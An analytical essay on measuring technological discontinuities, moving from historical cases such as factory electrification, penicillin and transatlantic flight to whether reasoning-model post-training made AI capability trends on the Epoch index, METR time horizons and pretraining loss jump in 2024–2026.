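The choice of what to measure matters at least as much as the timing. Devine's figures imply that American factories had about 4.6 million horsepower of electric motors in 1909, 15.6 million in 1919 and 33.7 million in 1929. Capacity more than tripled in the first decade but only roughly doubled in the second, which left it about four years behind the 1909–1919 exponential trend by 1929. A chart of the core technology would therefore have shown growth slowing in the 1920s, the decade in which factories gained the most.

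### Stalls and averages

AI Impacts does not count a gain that only catches up with the old trend. This rule could hide late payoffs, since many follow a long stall. It makes little difference for output per hour, because the index kept rising and the rule removes only ten years.

AI Impacts mostly tracks the best level reached so far, so it can miss a large gain that only recovers lost ground. For example, the rise in output per unit of capital in the 1920s was a dramatic change for factory owners, but it came after forty years of decline, and the 1929 figure was still a quarter below that of 1879. A list of records would show nothing for the 1920s, because the next record in Kendrick's table comes in 1948.

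Suppose a measure rises by one unit a year for twenty years, stalls for twenty, and then gains twenty units at once. A list of records has no entries during the stall. The gain equals 20 years of progress at the earlier rate, but it comes 20 years after the previous record, so the new record is zero years ahead. With yearly measurements, the stall lowers the average past rate to about half a unit a year. The same gain then equals about 39 years of progress and comes one year after the previous measurement, so it is 38 years ahead. Frequent measurement therefore makes a sudden gain after a stall easier to see, but it hides a moderate acceleration.

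Averages can hide a step in a different way. If converting to unit drive raised a factory's productivity by 50 percent overnight, and productivity otherwise grew by 1.5 percent a year, each factory would be about 27 years ahead of its own trend when it converted. But if 5 percent of factories converted each year for twenty years, the national average would be less than two years ahead after the first year.

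Most of AI Impacts' trends avoid this problem because they track the best performer instead of the average user. But the best performer usually changes first. Crocker was already reporting gains of 20 or 30 percent in 1901, so a record of the most productive factory in each industry might have shown the main advance two decades before the national surge. It would not have shown how long it took most factories to share the gain.

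### Four places where people expected a jump

If late payoffs often arrived suddenly, we should see that in some of the best-known cases that AI Impacts examined. Penicillin, long-distance communication, the cotton gin and transatlantic flight are all relevant but imperfect tests.

#### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but doctors could do little with it until chemists learned to purify it and companies learned to make it in bulk. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) attributes a ten-year delay largely to scepticism and disagreement about penicillin's properties. The first purification apparatus did not make enough of the drug to save the first patient.

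AI Impacts' staff chose to study syphilis as an important use of penicillin. *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found no discontinuity of more than ten years in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015, and no substantial discontinuity in cases between 1941 and 2008. Grace writes that deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been widely used.

From a brief look at the medical literature, Grace's team concluded that penicillin was not much more effective than the previous drug for patients who took it. But it was far less unpleasant, so patients were more likely to get treated, which is the kind of benefit that a measure of effectiveness leaves out. Even when the team tried to include this benefit, they saw no clear jump, because treatment was already improving very quickly. The previous drug was the first effective one, and doctors were still using mercury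 shortly before it.

The record of syphilis deaths is better evidence than most, because people care about deaths directly. But syphilis usually kills many years after infection, so even a perfect cure would probably have reduced deaths gradually. Penicillin also treats many other infections, so we can't tell from syphilis alone whether the drug's total value jumped.

#### Long-distance communication

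The late payoff from optical fibre does not stand out in AI Impacts' data. AI Impacts looked at total bandwidth across the Atlantic and at bandwidth multiplied by distance for communication in general, and Grace describes both as pretty smooth.

Korzekwa reports that the product of bandwidth and distance doubled every six years before fibre optics and every two years afterwards. Although progress tripled in speed, one year of it would put the figure only two years ahead of the old trend. He is unsure how to interpret the change, because a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate grows exponentially, fits the whole period of more than 150 years. On that curve, fibre continued an acceleration that was already under way.

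The sixteenfold gain that Sprint's new equipment offered in 1996 amounts to four doublings, or eight years of progress at the faster pace and 24 years at the older one. At the faster pace, it would not count as a discontinuity even if every cable in the world had improved on the same day. A carrier that upgraded a route still got sixteen times the capacity at once, so the smooth total is consistent with sudden gains on individual routes.

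#### The cotton gin

Whitney's gin of 1793 is reputed to have transformed the American cotton industry. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that the gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in the weight of cotton a worker could clean in a day. The early records are poor, so Grace did not judge the jump robust.

The gin's wider effects were no clearer. American cotton production seems to have grown as fast before the gin as after it, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years. The staff tentatively doubted that the gin greatly reduced the cost of cleaning cotton, though they thought a moderate, sudden improvement was possible. If they were right, people remember a sudden transformation more because the gin is famous than because of what it did. Historians' accounts of late payoffs could also exaggerate the effects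 of famous inventions.

#### Transatlantic flight

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is the best evidence that AI Impacts' method can detect a delayed gain. Passenger liners had been getting slowly faster for about eighty years. Aeroplanes were improving more quickly, but until then none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross without stopping. John Alcock and Arthur Brown's flight took about 16 hours and raised the record speed for a crossing about fourfold.

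Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could have flown as far as ocean liners sailed, its speed would have put it only about six years ahead of them in 1903. Even this overstates the lead, because it compares the aeroplane's top speed with the liners' average. Sixteen years of progress in flying speed then entered the record on one day, once aeroplanes had enough range. Longer range was an improvement in aeroplanes themselves, so it was not quite a complementary invention, but the lack of it kept gains in speed out of the record just as a missing complementary invention would have.

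Intercontinental missiles produced another such jump in 1957. A missile that coasts most of the way must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, far faster than any aeroplane of the time. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. Forecasters who know which requirement is holding a technology back may therefore be able to predict a sudden gain, even when they couldn't predict it from the record alone.

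### First versions are usually poor

The 1919 flight ended in a crash landing in Ireland. Regular passenger services by aeroplane across the North Atlantic began in 1939, twenty years after the jump in AI Impacts' data. In Korzekwa's experience of studying such inventions, the first version of a major new technology almost always has very little practical value.

His other examples include the first steam-powered ship to cross the Atlantic, which was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser, whose spot was too faint to photograph for publication. People trying to reach a milestone give up almost everything else. Alcock and Brown's aeroplane was a converted bomber that had to be built for range over everything that would have made it useful in war.

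The telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to transmit a message of 98 words, and it failed completely after three weeks. At that speed, a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts found a large, robust discontinuity because it measured the time needed to send 140 characters. If it had measured the time needed to send a long report, it would have found no improvement until there was a better cable. AI Impacts found another jump in 1866, when a lasting cable opened.

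Korzekwa also found that progress tends to speed up after a major advance. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but about every six months for more than fifteen years after the laser was invented in 1960. This twentyfold acceleration is large enough to see in yearly data. Surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months of the invention. Computer hardware is a counterexample, since it improved smoothly through several changes in its underlying technology.

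If these patterns are general, a list of milestones will often give an advance a date well before people benefited from it, and a measure of value may show little at first and then rise quickly. But Korzekwa did not test the patterns rigorously. He noticed them mainly in technologies that people had nominated as possible jumps, and he thought there was about an even chance that at least one of the four was mostly wrong.

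### When smooth trends feel sudden

Some critics think a smooth trend is weak evidence that change was gradual in the ways that matter. One version of this argument arose over GPT-3. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten's account of the debate between Christiano and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in how well models predicted a standard collection of text.

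Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that this score didn't show why GPT-3 was important. The model had gained abilities that nobody had predicted from the score, and the score didn't show which small improvement would take a model from almost useless to useful. Gwern added that a trend continues only because people keep finding new methods, so even a result exactly on the trend line can be a major discovery.

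Yudkowsky agreed with the first objection. He compared the argument for gradual progress to a shell game, in which people point to a smooth measure and then expect different, more important abilities to be smooth too. Christiano said he would predict gradual progress in the money people pay for AI, the jobs it does or any benchmark in use. He added that Yudkowsky should propose another measure if he thought those were the wrong ones.

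The history of factories partly supports both sides. Motor capacity grew smoothly, with no sign of the 1920s surge, as Gwern's argument would suggest. But output per hour is much closer to what factory owners cared about, and in yearly data it accelerated without jumping. So showing that one smooth measure is irrelevant doesn't show that the relevant one would jump. Christiano's demand for an alternative measure is reasonable, because without one nobody could ever show that progress had been gradual.

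Yudkowsky made a related argument in a 2021 discussion with Christiano. He accepted that some part of any process is continuous, but wrote that "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways". An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes contained much of the necessary technology, but they were not just slightly slower planes. An invention with 95 percent of the parts may therefore have far less than 10 percent of the effect.

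Much the same reasoning explains why late payoffs are possible, and transatlantic flight fits it well. Korzekwa's examples weaken the conclusion that the effect on society must also be sudden, because the first version with all the parts usually still works badly. Aeroplanes, for example, had little effect on travel for years after 1903. Nuclear weapons are his clearest exception. He suggests this is because the Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly and its materials were too scarce to spend on an impractical test device, so its engineers solved many practical problems before the first test.

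Whether a payoff looks sudden also depends on whether the data track individual users or a whole population. DSL was a sudden improvement for each household but a gradual one for the country. National data would help a telephone company plan its network, but they would not show the sudden improvement in any one house. For some dangers, such as a new weapon, the average may be irrelevant because one early user could be enough to cause the harm.

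### What a systematic miss would be

AI Impacts' method has systematic errors, which come from how it measures and so recur in the same direction however many cases it covers. It gives low scores to moderate accelerations in frequent data, and it misses recoveries from long stalls in a list of records. Adding another hundred trends on ship sizes or bridge spans would not help, because those trends don't measure cost and convenience, where many late payoffs occur.

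Most of the changes the method misses in frequent data are slope changes, which a study of steps has good reason to leave out, so these misses don't mean that the data hide many sudden steps. Penicillin and the cotton gin also give some reason to think that wider measures of value would have been less dramatic than people expected.

It is also not yet possible to say what fraction of late payoffs the method misses, because nobody has made a separate, unbiased count of them. Grace listed a more random sample of trends as future work. To be useful here, such a study would also have to record what the earliest users and the average user gained each year after all costs.

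## Did post-training make AI's own trend lines jump?

In his 2020 survey of fifty technologies, Sempere mentioned in passing that GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity for language models. Some readers disagreed, and their exchange raised a problem that reasoning models have since made more serious.

One reader objected that GPT-3 was close to a textbook case of gradual progress. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that prediction error fell regularly as models grew, so they paid for a much larger model, and the pattern held. On this view, any jump was in spending. A second reader thought what mattered was how far and how quickly GPT-3 had beaten the previous best error, not what the researchers had expected. A third made a point like Gwern's, that a model could be on trend in prediction error and still be a jump in reasoning, common sense or writing code, and that a jump in any strategically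 important ability would count.

They disagreed less than this suggests. The third reader didn't think GPT-3 had actually jumped in any such ability, and the first accepted that it could have. Neither cited a long series of reasoning or coding scores that could have settled whether it had.

How far GPT-3 was ahead of the trend depended on which of the existing measures was used. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the previous largest language model, which Microsoft had introduced a few months earlier. That model was about eleven times the size of GPT-2, from the year before, so GPT-3 was roughly eight months ahead of the trend in size. In *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, a later thread, one participant judged that ordinary progress would have taken another year or two to reach the same prediction error. The commercial gap was wider because OpenAI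 could sell access to GPT-3 in a way it couldn't with GPT-2. The trend in prediction error did not show in advance when customers would start to pay.

Reasoning models became more capable with little change in pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, which followed eleven months later. Their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. GPT-3, by contrast, had improved on pretraining loss, the measure that forecasters were watching.

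### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Long series of AI capability scores now exist, and the broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning training. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the others.

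The reasoning line also starts higher than the older line. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the older line at about 132.6. This step of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the reasoning line was nearly three years ahead of where the older line would have been. Only about a quarter of that lead came from the step, and the rest came from the steeper slope.

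The step is also less certain, because Epoch AI's 90 percent ranges for the next model's score on each line overlap on that date (133 to 141 for reasoning models, 127 to 138 for the others). Two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining provide better evidence. V3 scored 133.1 (range 128.6 to 135.6), and R1, released 25 days later, scored 139.7 (range 137.3 to 140.8). These ranges do not overlap, and the 6.6-point difference is about a year's progress on the older line.

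How far ahead of trend the first reasoning models were depends heavily on the rate of progress assumed before them. OpenAI's o1-mini came out twelve weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the previous record holder, and scored 6.6 points more. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the record had risen by only about 3 points a year, which by AI Impacts' formula puts o1-mini two years ahead. But starting the trend at GPT-4 makes it look too flat, because GPT-4 was so far ahead of its rivals that, as The Decoder reports, it led the index for about a year. In an earlier analysis going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found a rate of about 8 points a year before the acceleration and 15 after. At 8 points a year, o1-mini was only seven months ahead.

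That earlier analysis also dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. If that date is right, reasoning models can't have started the acceleration. However, Epoch AI warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the date may be wrong.

The statistical model behind the index determines how far apart two scores are, so a rise from 126 to 132 need not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 150 to 156. A change in slope could therefore partly reflect the scale.

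### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, at least has a natural unit. METR (2026) recalculated the series in January with a larger set of 228 tasks. Since 2019 the horizon had doubled every 196 days on average. The doubling time was 131 days for models from 2023 onwards, with a range of 107 to 161, and 89 days for models from 2024 onwards. These periods overlap, so they don't cleanly separate before from after, but the trend clearly steepened. Epoch AI estimated the acceleration at 40 percent and dated it to October 2024.

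Some of the steepening came from the choice of tasks. With METR's previous set of 170 tasks, the doubling time from 2023 onwards was 165 days. The new set lowered the horizons of GPT-4 models and raised GPT-5's, which made the trend steeper. Other choices matter less to the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

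A more serious problem affects the period when reasoning models arrived. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's new tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about 57 minutes in February 2025. Models crossed the easier range just as developers were introducing reasoning training, so even an ordinary improvement in ability would have produced an unusually large rise in the time horizon.

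The size of the jump is uncertain for the same reason. From GPT-4o to o3, the horizon grew about 24-fold in eleven months, to 119 minutes. That is 4.6 doublings, or nearly two and a half years of progress at the long-run rate. Taken at face value, this puts o3 about a year and a half ahead of trend, but some of that lead probably comes from the easy stretch. The data also cannot show whether progress jumped once, changed slope or accelerated smoothly. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds a doubling time of about 4.3 months if growth is exponential, but other growth curves fit about as well.

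The most recent measurements are even harder to interpret because the best models fail too few of the test tasks. For this reason, METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR had also measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

METR (2026) also published a check in March that shows how fragile the top figures are. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which fell to about 7 when the publicly available tasks were left out. When METR instead counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the model's record had only improved. This happened because failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which moved the point of 50 percent success toward longer tasks.

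By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure. A jump in 2026 might therefore not show up in time horizons at all.

### A maths index, and a test that did not speed up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four series in the same way. Besides its own index and METR's horizons, it built an index from several sets of maths problems, ranging from school competitions to research-level questions. The index assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

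σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model can then earn a higher score by solving harder questions, even after it has mastered the easy ones.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each series, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to only the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. On all three series, including the maths index, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on each series, so the two-line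 model is not the only good description of the data.

The fourth series, WeirdML, showed no acceleration; a single straight line fitted its scores best. WeirdML tests whether a model can write working machine-learning code for unusual problems in five attempts without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of work. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

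WeirdML matters because the other three series consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and where developers were trying to improve performance. If all three measure what reinforcement learning teaches best, the fact that they bend together is closer to one observation than to three independent ones. They are still good evidence of a jump in programming and mathematics, but much weaker evidence about tasks with no clear right answer.

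### Converting gains into years

Compute-equivalent gains offer another way to judge the size of a jump, because they express an improvement as extra training compute. If training compute normally grows at a steady rate, then

years ahead = ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth in compute)

In September 2025, Epoch AI put growth in the compute behind the largest training runs at fivefold a year. A fivefold gain is then worth one year, and the tenfold gain it estimated for reasoning training is worth about 1.4 years. Using 4.5 instead of 5 would hardly change these results, but other definitions of normal growth change them a lot:

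| Assumed normal growth | 5-fold gain | 10-fold gain | 20-fold gain | Gain needed for ten years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Compute of the largest runs, 5-fold a year | 1.0 years | 1.4 years | 1.9 years | 9.8 million-fold |
| The same, plus better algorithms, 17.5-fold a year | 0.6 years | 0.8 years | 1.0 years | 2.7 trillion-fold |
| Compute of the best-performing models, 3-fold in 2.5 years | 3.7 years | 5.2 years | 6.8 years | 81-fold |

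The second row multiplies the fivefold growth by Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. A forecaster in 2024 would have expected both kinds of progress, so this row is a fairer measure of the surprise, although some of the algorithmic progress may be post-training.

The last row uses Epoch AI's observation that, two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models had used less than three times its training compute. At that pace, an 81-fold gain would count as a discontinuity. But compute grew slowly in those years partly because developers were getting so much out of post-training, so that pace is a poor guide to how fast compute would have grown without it.

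Based on the first two rows, a tenfold gain equals ten to seventeen months. The lead was between seven months and two years on the Epoch index and about a year and a half on METR's horizons. These figures are all far below ten years, and they agree fairly well, though they draw on some of the same models and tests.

### Ten years is too long for AI

Ten years of normal progress often improves ships or bridges only modestly, but it improves AI enormously. At the old rate, ten years adds about 64 points on the Epoch index, roughly the gap between Meta's LLaMA-13B, an early 2023 model, and Claude Fable 5. On METR's scale, ten years brings a 400,000-fold increase, which would take a model from five-minute tasks to projects that would occupy one person for about 17 years.

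Even extreme spending would not have produced a jump large enough to pass a ten-year threshold for unusual progress. In the exchange over GPT-3, one reader imagined a secret American project that had spent a trillion dollars when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. That 10,000-fold increase would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend at the growth rates of the time, or 5.7 years ahead at fivefold annual growth.

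A jump matters to people trying to prepare if it takes away time they were counting on. If a company needs a year to build protection against a dangerous ability that it expects in eighteen months, a jump equal to nine months of progress leaves it three months short. A steeper slope can do as much harm without a jump. If progress becomes 2.2 times as fast, as it did on the Epoch index, an ability that seemed three years away arrives in about sixteen months.

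The threshold for a jump in AI should therefore probably be between six months and a year of progress. Much smaller jumps are hard to tell from noise, since METR's uncertainty of about a factor of two in each direction equals four to six months of progress. They also matter less because the typical model leads the Epoch index for only about seven weeks, according to The Decoder. By this standard, the arrival of reasoning models was a jump or close to one.

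### How much of this was post-training?

There is a strong case that post-training made the trend lines jump in 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek's score rose by 6.6 points with the pretraining unchanged. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its score on the Epoch index rose from 126 to 153. But within the same few months, developers did more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out their reasoning, and let them use far more computation on each question, so we can't separate the effects of these changes using the trend lines alone.

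Release dates make the size of the jump uncertain by a few months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. If it had held back its first reasoning models for as long, the nine-month step in the index would have shrunk to about two months. More frequent releases can also make progress look faster, but the acceleration remained when Epoch AI checked for this by filling in the days between releases.

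Since early 2026, pretraining has sped up too. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how pretraining loss is calculated with the example "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word. The pretraining loss is the average of this value over every word fragment in a text.

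Cotra and Denain found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The typical probability a model gives the correct fragment had been rising by about 2 percent a year and is now rising by about 17 percent. If the new rate held until GPT-6.2 came out in November, the loss was then about 4.6 years ahead of its old trend. That lead is larger than the one the Epoch index gained in the 21 months after reasoning models arrived, and it is in the core technology.

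The measurement is limited to 13 models and one small collection of OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so if the figures don't correct for this, they understate some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the later acceleration.

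In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers another, fairly ordinary explanation for the acceleration, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of accumulated research took effect all at once, and the company then had spare computing power for several larger runs. On this account, much of the acceleration is a recovery from a stall and could soon end.

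Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note that finds a break in the trend of OpenAI's loss but, surprisingly, none in two capability measures, the Epoch index and METR's own index. The note tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Alternatively, gains from pretraining may have made up for slowing gains from post-training, which would leave the total rising at the same rate. The September edition of the Epoch index also contains no GPT-6 model, so it covers only the first few months of faster pretraining.

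Combining developers into one frontier may also hide differences in when each one sped up. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 break occurred only in OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's kept to their old trend until late 2025 and then sped up by a similar factor. Epoch AI's scores roughly fit this account. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

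The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is disputed. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). It thought AI's help with research probably explained much of this, though it had no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist thinks it looks more like large-scale reasoning training reaching Anthropic a year after OpenAI. If so, post-training caused a break in each company's trend in a different year, much as unit drive reached different factories in different years, and the industry's trend line shows only whichever company was leading.

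Whether post-training made the trend lines jump affects which measures can give warning. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to propose common limits on AI development based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan, who released Anthropic's loss curve in reply, considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks a limit based on it has drawbacks that other measures would have to cover. One drawback, Lorica reports, is that a cap on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning. A limit based only on pretraining loss would have allowed o3 if it allowed GPT-4o.
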